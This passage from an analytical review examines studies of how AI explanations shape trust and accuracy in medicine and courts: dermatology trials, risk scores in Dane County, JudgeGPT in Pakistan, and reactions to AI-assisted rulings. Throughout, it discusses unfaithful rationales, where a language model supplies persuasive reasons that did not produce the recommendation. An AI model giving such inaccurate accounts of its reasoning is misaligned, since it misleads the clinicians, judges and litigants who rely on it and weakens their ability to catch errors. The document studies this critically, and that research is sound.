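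Poor explanations could also be persuasive. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the software was right, laypeople did about 12 points better with low-rated text than with low-rated heat maps, and about nine points better than with low-rated sets of similar images. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

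The physicians had the harder task of naming the diagnosis themselves from photographs of 34 possible skin conditions. Their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without help, and the software raised this by about 21 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points when the software showed only its diagnosis and confidence, but 17.7 points when it gave written explanations. Zewe reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, although this difference was not statistically significant.

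Wrong advice hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes expertise as a "firewall". In an interview there, lead author Orson Xu says experts can check an explanation against what they know, while for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

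This account is plausible, but the experiment gives it limited support. Physicians who were correct about one time in nine could not become much less accurate. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the software's wrong diagnosis would get the same score, even though the advice had changed their mind.

To separate the effect of training from that of the task, the researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students were about seven percentage points more likely than the physicians to be "deferential" (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13), meaning that they gave correct final answers only when the software was right. But this definition also covers people who ignored the software and misread the images it got wrong on their own. Less skilled participants would therefore tend to look more deferential even if they followed the advice no more often.

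The physicians also resisted the advice less when they saw it before forming their own opinion. With written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher if the advice came first. But written explanations also gave physicians a better idea of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI.

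An image classifier made each diagnosis, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons to support it. When the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V matched the mole's features to the standard criteria for melanoma, noting for example that its two halves differed. It would presumably have justified a correct diagnosis of melanoma in the same way. The laypeople who benefited from correct advice were therefore responding to reasons that did not come from the classifier. No group in the study saw explanations of how the classifier had actually reached its diagnosis, so the study cannot show whether laypeople would have trusted such explanations more or less.

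### Reasons that match the clinician's own

A clinician may trust an aid more if it gives the reasons they would have given. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) tested this with 116 clinicians who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. In the first phase, the clinicians worked alone and chose from a list the features behind each diagnosis, such as grey patterns or white lines. In the second phase, they saw the software's diagnosis. In the third, they also saw which features the software had detected and where.

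Unlike GPT-4V's explanations, these listed the features that determined the diagnosis. The software predicted each feature separately and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two from the melanoma list. The network could still have used a shortcut to detect one of those features.

The software's diagnoses raised the clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations brought it to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agreement with wrong diagnoses rose from 63.0% without explanations to 67.9% with them, which was not statistically significant either.

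The paper reports that trust rose by 17.5% on average, but the average trust score rose only from about 6.7 to about 7.0, or roughly 3%. The 17.5% is probably an average of the percentage changes for individual images, in which a rise from 1 to 2 counts as 100%. Growing familiarity with the software may also have raised trust, since every clinician saw the explanations in the last phase.

The researchers then compared each clinician's own reasons with the software's. They measured the overlap as

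2 × number of shared features ÷ (number the clinician chose + number the software listed).

If a clinician chose three features and the software listed two, with one in common, the overlap would be 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. The researchers looked only at the 871 cases in which the clinician and the software had reached the same diagnosis, so that agreement about the diagnosis would not distort the result. In these cases, trust was slightly higher when the reasons overlapped more (correlation 0.087). Trust scores from the second phase, when clinicians had not yet seen the software's reasons, were not correlated with overlap.

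The effect is real but very small, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in trust. Whether clinicians agreed with the software's diagnosis mattered far more. Their average trust score was 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they did not.

Treating matching reasons as evidence makes sense between colleagues. If a second dermatologist independently mentions the same grey pattern, it probably influenced both of them. For a decision aid, the strength of this evidence depends on the ratio

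P(matching reasons | the aid used the medical feature) ÷ P(matching reasons | the aid used a shortcut).

Suppose a clinician initially thinks the aid is equally likely to have used the medical feature or a shortcut. If the aid's rationale is faithful, it might match the clinician's reasons 80% of the time when the aid used the medical feature and 20% of the time when it used a shortcut. A match is then four times as likely when the aid used the medical feature, so seeing one should raise the clinician's belief that the aid used it from 50% to 80%.

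Now suppose that a language model writes the textbook argument for whatever diagnosis the aid has reached. Its text might match the clinician's reasons 80% of the time whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is one, so a match should leave the clinician's belief in the diagnosis at 50%. But the clinician sees the same words in both cases and may become more confident in both.

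Heat maps can mislead in a similar way. Chanda and colleagues describe a dermatologist who sees a highlight on the lower left of a mole, finds a recognised sign of melanoma there, and assumes the software used it. The software might instead have used a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark in the same area, if these happened to predict melanoma in the training images.

### Why the reviews find mixed results

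*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants making decisions. Thirteen of the studies measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse with explanations than with the same kind of advice unexplained. Ten studies measured trust or related attitudes, which rose in four, fell in three and did not change in three.

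In two of the studies, explanations lowered clinicians' trust in the software or their sense of understanding it when its advice was wrong, which could help them reject that advice. In two others, explanations led clinicians to accept correct advice more often. But three studies found that explanations made wrong advice more persuasive. Two of those three also found that explanations improved performance overall, as they did for the laypeople judging moles.

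Trust was a poor guide to whether explanations helped. One study in the review found that explanations lowered trust but improved performance, while another found that they raised trust but worsened performance. Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for "appropriate trust", where clinicians rely on the software when it is likely to improve on their own judgement.

The evidence on trust alone is also weak. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, reviewed ten studies of practising clinicians. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, they could increase or decrease trust, depending on how clear and coherent they were. One study had only two physicians, and the reviewers judged all ten to have at least a moderate risk of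 bias.

One study in that review involved 41 practitioners deciding on chemotherapy prescriptions. They accepted recommendations more readily when these came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them recognise incorrect recommendations. Interviews by the same team suggest this was because some clinicians skipped explanations that seemed long or redundant, while others looked in them for confirmation of what they already thought. Neither habit would expose an explanation that misstates how the system reached its recommendation.

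Expertise may explain some of the disagreement. In another study in the review, 223 physicians read X-rays with or without marks showing the relevant area. The marks improved the diagnoses of emergency and internal medicine physicians but not those of radiologists, presumably because radiologists already knew where to look.

Many studies of medical images also find that explanations add little once clinicians have the prediction. A 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the software's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. However, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*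 (2025), an eye-tracking follow-up to the melanoma study, did report better diagnoses with explanations.

Some positive results follow almost directly from the study design. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, and lists this as a limitation. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the advice more often will improve their accuracy, even a confident but meaningless explanation.

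Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed clinicians' decisions over time. Twelve used simulated software whose advice the researchers had written or chosen, and just three used language models.

### Correct advice with an unfaithful rationale

Many experiments vary whether the advice is right, but few keep the advice right and vary whether the rationale is faithful. Three studies come close to the second design. Kayser's team varied the factual correctness of explanations for correct advice. Jabbour's team showed clinicians heat maps that revealed the AI's reliance on a bad cue, but did not compare them with reassuring maps that hid it. The dermatology study used a separate model to write reasons for both correct and wrong diagnoses.

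*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026), an interview study, comes closest to the missing comparison. The researchers interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about software that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. They showed each participant two patients for whom the warning was correct. For each patient, two explanation methods each listed three main factors behind the warning. For one patient, the top factor from one method matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but the other method didn't list that vital sign at all. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

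These discrepancies did not greatly concern the participants as long as the warning was accurate. Six of the 14 indicated that accurate predictions mattered more to their trust than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said she would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because the staff would examine the patient anyway. Others thought different evidence could properly lead to the same conclusion.

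That attitude is reasonable for an alarm, whose main purpose is to bring someone to the bedside, but it is riskier if the clinician uses the listed factors to choose a treatment. Twelve participants also said they trusted the software more when it agreed with their own thinking. One doctor preferred one of the two methods because "it fits with my ground truth". This checks only whether the list is plausible, and an unfaithful list could also seem plausible.

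Rahman and colleagues recorded what 14 people said about two cases, not what they would do during a shift. They also judged the explanations against the vital sign that triggered the alarm, but the model may have based its prediction on something else. The study therefore shows that clinicians may tolerate a doubtful explanation for a correct warning, but it does not show how much an unfaithful explanation changes their trust.

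Placebo explanations could help to measure whether clinicians respond to the content of a reason or only to its presence. A placebo explanation has the form of a reason but contains no information about the recommendation, such as "The system suggests pneumonia because its analysis of the image supports this diagnosis." If clinicians trusted advice as much with this sentence as with a real explanation, they would be responding only to the presence of a reason. Among the evidence that explanations can raise confidence in a prediction without good cause, Kayser and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment on placebo explanations by Eiband and colleagues, which was conducted outside medicine. The closest medical evidence here is the laypeople's trust in low-rated text, but even that text contained some information about the mole.

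A direct test could use software known to recognise collapsed lungs by the chest drain. All the clinicians would receive the same correct diagnoses. One group would read that the software had detected the drain, another that it had detected the edge of the collapsed lung, and a third would read a placebo explanation. The researchers would have to ask how far each clinician would rely on the software for a new patient without a drain. They could not judge the result by accuracy on the original patients, because accepting the advice would be right in every group.

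## How do explained AI recommendations affect judges and the people they judge?

The best-studied decision aids in courts are risk scores. They offer less explanation than the software in the experiments on X-rays and skin photographs, typically just a number and the few recorded facts behind it. Language models that draft legal text became available to judges more recently, and much less is known about their effects.

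### A risk score in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at an arrested person's first hearing whether to release them on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to impose cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment in these hearings. The assessment uses nine factors, covering age and criminal history, to score the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond. The judge received the assessment in a random half of the cases.

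The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests. The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of them, and the recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision in those cases. Showing the judge the assessment raised agreement with the recommendation by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), a net change of about one decision in 18.

It is harder to tell whether the changed decisions were better. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if the judge released someone who then committed a new crime, or imposed cash bail on someone who would not have committed one if released on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, because the defendant did not get a signature bond.

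Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose 70 of every 100 defendants would commit no new crime if released on a signature bond. That share should be about the same whether or not the judge sees the assessment. If the judge gives signature bonds to 50 of those 70 without the assessment and to 48 with it, needless cash bail decisions rise from 20 to 22. The researchers can measure this increase without knowing the figure of 70, because two fewer harmless releases always mean two more needless cash bail decisions.

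This method showed no significant change in the overall rate of wrong decisions or in either type of error. There was also no clear sign that the assessment helped the judge choose which recommendations to override. Automatically following its recommendations would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did. The judge's unaided decisions were better than automatic compliance for anyone who considers a needless cash bail at least 1.78 times as harmful as a release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios, the data did not favour either. Llama 3, an open language model that has since been superseded, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

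These interim results cover about 40% of the cases in the trial, and they measure the effect of seeing a recommendation, not the effect of the reasons behind it. The assessment is a simple formula, so its listed factors do determine the score. The trial therefore can't show how a judge would respond to a rationale that misstates the basis for a recommendation.

### Scores that judges often override

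In a wider review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026, *Man and Machine*) similarly conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Their evidence comes mostly from the United States and includes a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies. The meta-analysis found small reductions in jailing and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

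Laboratory studies also found modest effects, though their participants were mostly members of the public. In one, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than that algorithm alone.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. In Virginia, the influence of an algorithm's sentencing recommendations declined over time. The review notes that the judge in Dane County followed the assessment in 70% of the cases where it was available. The judge would have made most of those decisions without the assessment, so that figure overstates its influence.

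Judges who override a score may add useful information or rely on a bad cue. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct.

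Risk scores might have had larger effects if judges had followed them more often, or if the scores had been better. In a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, using a machine-learning model to decide whom to release could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. But the simulation assumed that judges would follow the model's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi excluded software that drafts documents, so their finding of modest effects does not apply to it.

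### A language model in Pakistan's courts

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) tested such software in Pakistan's trial courts. The assistant, JudgeGPT, combined OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a search engine covering about 128,000 court opinions and 943 statutes. For each question, it retrieved ten passages and cited them in footnotes that judges could open to check the source.

The researchers randomly divided 1,559 volunteer judges from 118 district courts into three groups. The volunteers made up about half of the country's trial judges. One group received the assistant and targeted training of six 90-minute lectures on using it for legal work and checking its output. Another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the control group received only the general course. The table shows how much more the first two groups used the assistant than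 the control group, which had no access.

| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and targeted training | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| Assistant and general course | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General course only | 182 | – | – |

Access alone therefore led to little use. Even in the control group, about 55% of judges later described themselves as frequent users of generative AI. The share was about 13 percentage points higher in the group with targeted training.

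To measure speed, the researchers used yearly court records, which exist only for whole districts. They compared districts by the share of judges who had received the assistant with targeted training in March 2024. A district with the median share, about 20%, resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with no such judges, or 6.3% of the average district's total.

This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the three groups. A district's share depended partly on how many of its judges had volunteered, and districts with keen judges might have sped up anyway. If the whole gain came from the trained judges, each must have resolved nearly a third more cases, a very large effect. The number of cases closed nationally also rose by half between 2023 and 2024. The analysis removes the part of that rise common to all districts, but not differences between districts that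 had other causes. Districts with high and low shares did follow similar trends before 2024, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

The researchers found no sign that faster work meant worse decisions. Appeals, which averaged about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases, fell by less than 1%. These were appeals within the trial courts, and it may take years to learn how many of the decisions higher courts reverse.

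They also examined opinions that judges had written before and after the course. GPT-5-mini, a small language model, compared pairs of opinions by the same judge on clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality, with no indication of which came first. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons in the group with targeted training, against 42% in the control group. This analysis covered only 259 judges, and a joint test of both groups with the assistant found no significant effect (p = 0.19). Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample of the comparisons. Excluding ties, their choices matched the model's 71% of the time and each other's 73% of the time.

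The study therefore gave a noisy measure of whether the reasoning in the opinions was plausible. It did not measure whether the reasons were faithful or check whether the cited authorities supported the rulings. It did count references to statutes and precedents, which averaged 7.4 per opinion in the control group and an estimated three or so fewer in both groups with the assistant. Neither drop was significant on its own, but the joint test suggested that the assistant had some effect (p = 0.037).

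### Whose reasons are in a drafted ruling?

According to Mehmood and colleagues, JudgeGPT's chat records show that judges asked for information about the law or procedure in nearly 60% of their requests. In about a fifth, they had already decided the outcome and wanted help with the wording. In another fifth, they handed over more substantial work, such as deciding who should win, working out the reasoning or writing an opinion from the bare facts. Targeted training led judges to use JudgeGPT more for editing and summarising and less for open-ended legal questions, where the model is more likely to invent an answer.

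A judge who has already made the decision and asks an AI assistant only for wording may still get reasons from it. One of the researchers' examples of such a request is "The defendant is acquitted. Draft the order." It contains no reasons, so the assistant would have to supply them. The published ruling could then be correct and well argued while giving reasons that played no part in the judge's decision.

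Judges can also misdescribe their decisions when no software is involved. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges setting bail claimed to weigh many factors, including criminal history, employment and local ties, but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In US trademark cases, courts applied tests with up to thirteen factors, but only two seemed to affect the result. Some of the other factors may have mattered but been redundant, as in the medical removal tests.

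A judge's reasons are therefore an imperfect standard for measuring a decision aid's reasons. Drafting software could still make judges' reasons worse. A judge who writes an opinion has to find arguments for the result, and may change their mind if they can't. A model can produce fluent arguments for either result, which removes that check.

### Why a draft might influence a judge more than a number

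A drafted rationale probably influences judges more than a risk score does. This is an inference, because no experiment appears to have given judges the same recommendation with and without the drafted rationale.

One reason is that rejecting a draft takes more effort than ignoring a number, because the judge must write a replacement. The judges in the Pakistan trial decided an average of 115 cases a month, which leaves little time for rewriting.

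A draft based on the whole case file can also cover many more facts than a risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges notice things a score does not record, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and this gives them grounds to override it. With a fuller draft, the judge may see less reason to think the software has missed something, even if the facts in the draft did not produce the recommendation.

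Finally, in the medical experiments, written explanations made clinicians and laypeople more likely to accept wrong advice. Judges may be vulnerable too, since experiments cited in the review found that they are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A draft that supports a judge's first impression would give the judge plenty of reasons to stick with it.

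On the other hand, judges assess arguments for a living, and a draft gives them more to check than a number does. A judge who finds a misquoted statute may distrust the rest of the document. Lawyers for the two sides will also have argued many of the same points. The effect of a draft could therefore depend on whether judges can see its faults, and they usually can't see when its stated reasons differ from the ones that produced the AI's recommendation.

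### How explanations affect the losing side

Defendants in the Dane County trial did not know whether the judge had seen the assessment, so it could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision. The trial therefore could not show how people react to rulings they know were made with AI. Evidence on those reactions comes from members of the public responding to described or imagined cases.

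According to a November 2026 ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another learned how it reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

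Explanations raised confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22, and emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. They also lowered the average intention to appeal, from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked and 4.33 with an explanation of how it had reached the recommendation.

The two kinds of explanation had similar effects, lowering the intention to appeal by 0.80 and 0.93 points. The losing party can't tell from a description of how software works whether it made a mistake in their case, so most of the effect probably did not come from people examining the reasons for the ruling and finding them sound. The researchers attribute the effect to people feeling that the process was fair. A sense of being respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

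Courts have good reason to treat people with respect whatever the outcome. But an explanation could convey respect whether it was true or false. The study also measured what people said they would do after losing an imaginary case. Someone facing prison or the loss of a home would have more at stake and might take a lawyer's advice before deciding whether to appeal.

Having a human judge can reassure people in a similar way. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but the gap narrowed when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret or when the parties had a hearing. People seemed to prefer human judges mainly because they believed humans reach more accurate outcomes and consider cases more thoroughly.

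In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), three of the same researchers and two colleagues ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, who evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Each decision was made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Human review eliminated the fairness gap between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the human gave the recommendation minimal scrutiny. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

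A cursory human review satisfied most people, which would be surprising if they valued human judges for their thoroughness. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. Together with the Dublin results, this suggests that a human signature and an explanation could each make a ruling more acceptable without making it more accurate, though neither study tested the two together.

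### Errors that nobody appeals

*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two benefits of letting people contest a ruling: helping courts correct errors and respecting the dignity of the people involved. The paper also discusses how faithful an explanation must be to let people contest judicial AI. The distinction matters because an unfaithful explanation might make people feel respected while making errors harder to find.

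Suppose, as a made-up example, that a court rules against 1,000 people and 100 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 30% of people appeal, whether their ruling is right or wrong. Faithful explanations help people recognise mistakes, so 40% of those with a wrong ruling appeal, compared with 20% of those with a correct one. Unfaithful explanations reassure both groups equally, so 24% of each group appeal.

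| Explanation | Appeals | Wrong rulings that reach a higher court |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 30 |
| Faithful | 220 | 40 |
| Unfaithful | 240 | 24 |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals, but ten more errors reach the higher court with the faithful explanation and six fewer with the unfaithful one. The unfaithful explanation would do more harm if it hid the mistake that the losing party could have challenged. For example, someone whose risk score was high because of another person's conviction might not contest the score if the explanation mentioned only their age and employment.

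No study found so far has tested this by giving people explanations known to be false and measuring whether they appeal. The Dublin study supports one step of the argument, that explanations can lower people's intention to appeal. It does not show whether people would respond differently to a false explanation, or whether explanations deter people with good grounds for appeal as easily as those without.

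When a ruling is correct but its explanation is unfaithful, the losing party may give up little by not appealing, because they would probably lose again. But a challenge might have exposed the cue behind the recommendation, such as a defendant's postcode, before it led to a wrong ruling in someone else's case.

This also makes appeal rates an ambiguous measure of quality. In Pakistan, the rate may have hardly changed because the rulings were as good as before, or because they got slightly worse while their reasons became more convincing to the losing side. The fall was tiny and the study did not record what litigants thought, so there is no particular evidence for the second explanation. To distinguish the two explanations, someone would have to review a sample of the rulings that nobody appealed.

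## How does a false rationale lead to later errors?

A correct recommendation with a false rationale does not directly harm the first patient. The harm comes later, when the cue behind that recommendation leads to a wrong one, which the clinician is now less inclined to doubt. The amount of harm depends on how often the cue fails and how many of the resulting errors the clinician catches.

Consider an illustrative aid, with made-up numbers, that relies on a cue instead of the disease. The cue matches the truth in 95% of cases at Hospital A but only 60% at Hospital B, much as the X-ray shortcuts failed when researchers changed the source of the images. Clinicians catch half of the wrong advice when it comes without reasons, but only 30% when a persuasive rationale comes with it. They never overrule correct advice. If *p* is the share of cases in which the cue is right and *c* is the share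 of wrong advice that clinicians catch, then

final errors per 1,000 cases = 1,000 × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*).

| | Wrong recommendations | Final errors without the rationale | Final errors with it | Added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 50 | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Hospital B | 400 | 200 | 280 | 80 |

The rationale raises errors by 40% at both hospitals, which affects ten more patients at A and 80 more at B. Staff at A could easily miss the ten extra cases and recommend the aid to colleagues at B.

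### When the rationale also prevents mistakes

In practice, clinicians sometimes overrule correct advice, and a rationale may stop them. If they do so in a share *w* of the cases where the advice is right, the formula becomes

final errors per 1,000 cases = 1,000 × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) + *p* × *w*].

Suppose the rationale cuts *w* from 5% to 2%. Errors now fall from 72.5 to 54 per 1,000 at Hospital A but still rise from 230 to 292 at Hospital B. The rationale reduces errors overall only where the cue is right more than about 87% of the time. A trial at Hospital A would therefore support showing the rationale, but that conclusion would be wrong for Hospital B.

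In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students in China chose drugs for 15 patients, with advice from GPT-4o that was right 73% of the time. Adding GPT-4o's explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. With effects of that size, explanations improve overall accuracy whenever the advice is right more than about 44% of the time. They would prevent about 57 errors per 1,000 cases at Hospital A and 18 at Hospital B.

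The result is worse than average for students who were competent but suitably unsure of themselves. They gained only 3.6 points from explanations of correct advice and lost 12.4 points from explanations of wrong advice. For them, explanations would prevent about 28 errors per 1,000 cases at Hospital A and cause about 28 at Hospital B. These calculations assume the effects stay the same as the aid gets worse. Clinicians at Hospital B might instead notice that the aid was often wrong and start ignoring it, whether or not it explained its advice.

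Khanna and colleagues did not check whether GPT-4o's explanations were faithful. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Be Fooled*, came closer to testing correct advice with false reasons, though outside medicine. They asked 160 members of the US public to identify the architectural style of buildings. The AI's advice was always correct, so anyone who got a building wrong with its help had overruled correct advice. This happened in 12.1% of cases with advice alone, 7.5% with correct explanations and 14.0% with false ones. The rate with false explanations was significantly different, statistically, from the rate with correct explanations, but not from the rate with advice alone.

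False reasons therefore did not prevent wrongful overruling in this experiment. But they described features of a different style from the one the AI had named, so an attentive reader could see the mismatch. A medical rationale written to support the aid's recommendation would usually fit it, and might reassure clinicians as much as a true one. To fill in the example properly, researchers would need to measure *c* and *w* for rationales that are convincing but known to be unfaithful.

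### Learning a false rule

An unfaithful rationale can mislead a clinician about the AI aid alone or about the disease as well. Suppose an aid recognises pneumonia from a metal marker on the X-ray but cites a shadow on the lung. If the shadow is there and is a sign of pneumonia, the clinician learns something true about the disease but wrongly concludes that the aid can interpret lung images. If the shadow is absent or unrelated to pneumonia, the clinician may also learn something false about the disease. Researchers have mostly studied errors about the task, which are easier to measure than false beliefs about the software.

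Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, showed that such errors can continue after people stop using the aid. Participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had a fictitious disease. For half the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light, and for the others, if it had more light cells than dark. Everyone practised the rule first. A simulated AI then labelled each sample for some participants. In the first two experiments, it labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly, but it was always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

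In the second and third experiments, with 199 and 197 participants, those who had used the AI also did a phase without it. The table shows how often participants misclassified the 40/60 samples.

| Experiment | Order of work | Errors in first phase | Errors in second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | With AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third | With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
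| Third | Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake when they later worked without it. They also tended to extend the mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule could not classify. In the third experiment, they classified an average of 3.7 of these five samples in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 2.7 for people who had not yet used it. About 81% of participants in that experiment said they had detected errors in the AI's advice, so noticing errors did not fully protect them from its bias.

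Because the AI gave only labels, these experiments show that a bias can pass to users without a rationale, but not whether a rationale would make the bias last longer. The unaided phase also directly followed the assisted one, and Vicente and Matute acknowledge that participants may have needed time to start looking carefully again. The bias lasted for 25 or 40 images, but it may fade before a clinic the following week.

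Spitzer and colleagues tested what people learn from the reasons they are given. After the assisted task, participants classified six more buildings without help and then described each style in their own words. A language model scored these descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

| Help during the main task | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
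|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct reasons | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and false reasons | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The paper's figures do not establish its conclusion that false explanations damaged people's ability to do the task alone. People given false reasons did about as well as people given only the advice, and the nine-point gap between false and correct reasons was not statistically significant. People's descriptions of the building styles are better evidence of harm, because those given false reasons described the styles significantly worse than those who saw only the advice. They had apparently learned to recognise the buildings from the correct labels but learned a worse account of what distinguishes them.

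A doctor in that position could pass an exam and still mislead a student. But the participants were novices, and a specialist who already knows the signs of a disease is less likely to learn false ones.

Medical trainees fall between these two groups. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomized trial with 111 students. Solan (2026), in *Study*, reports that the students had finished their foundational courses but not begun their main hospital placements. They answered 25 questions in the style of the US licensing examination with no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a misleading one. The misleading explanations often drew a false conclusion from accurate premises.

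Students' accuracy was 21% without explanations, 23% with correct ones and 9% with misleading ones. In the misleading group, 70% of errors were the wrong option the explanation promoted, compared with 25% in the control group. Both kinds of explanation raised confidence from 1.4 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students who saw misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

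The trial is good evidence that novices follow false reasons, but the students could see the explanations while answering. Solan reports no later test without explanations, so the trial does not show that the students learned a false rule. Students given correct explanations still got 77% of the questions wrong, which is odd. The correct explanations may have pointed to an answer less plainly than the misleading ones, which would exaggerate the difference between their effects. Real rationales are often partly right, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that earlier experiments compared correct explanations with deliberately misleading ones and did not test degrees of error.

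There is a little evidence from practising clinicians. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians began to decide differently after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong's team believed that the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria and adopted them. If so, a clinician could pick up a shortcut from the recommendations alone, and a plausible rationale would then make the habit seem justified even though the clinician had not learned it from the rationale.

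### Checking less after a run of correct answers

At Hospital A, where the aid is right 95% of the time, a clinician has about a 36% chance of seeing 20 correct recommendations in a row (0.95²⁰). That record is good evidence that the aid works there, but it doesn't show which cue the aid uses, because a shortcut and a genuine sign of disease that were equally accurate would be equally likely to produce it.

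Feedback usually helps people learn when to rely on software. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of earlier experiments, found that explanations were associated with better joint human–AI performance when participants received feedback and worse performance when they did not. But feedback on the final diagnosis would keep confirming a shortcut as long as it produced correct diagnoses. To recognize the shortcut, clinicians would need to be told which cue it relies on or see cases in which that cue fails.

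If the AI's good record makes clinicians less careful, the number of extra errors again depends on where they work. In the original example, if the share of wrong advice they catch falls from 30% to 20%, errors with the rationale rise from 35 to 40 per 1,000 at Hospital A and from 280 to 320 at Hospital B. A doctor who trained at A and then moved to B would still have the habit of checking less carefully.

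Vicente and Matute's earlier experiments show people becoming less careful over time. In the second and third experiments, participants misclassified more of the 40/60 samples in the later part of the assisted phase than in the earlier part. Either growing trust or fatigue could explain this.

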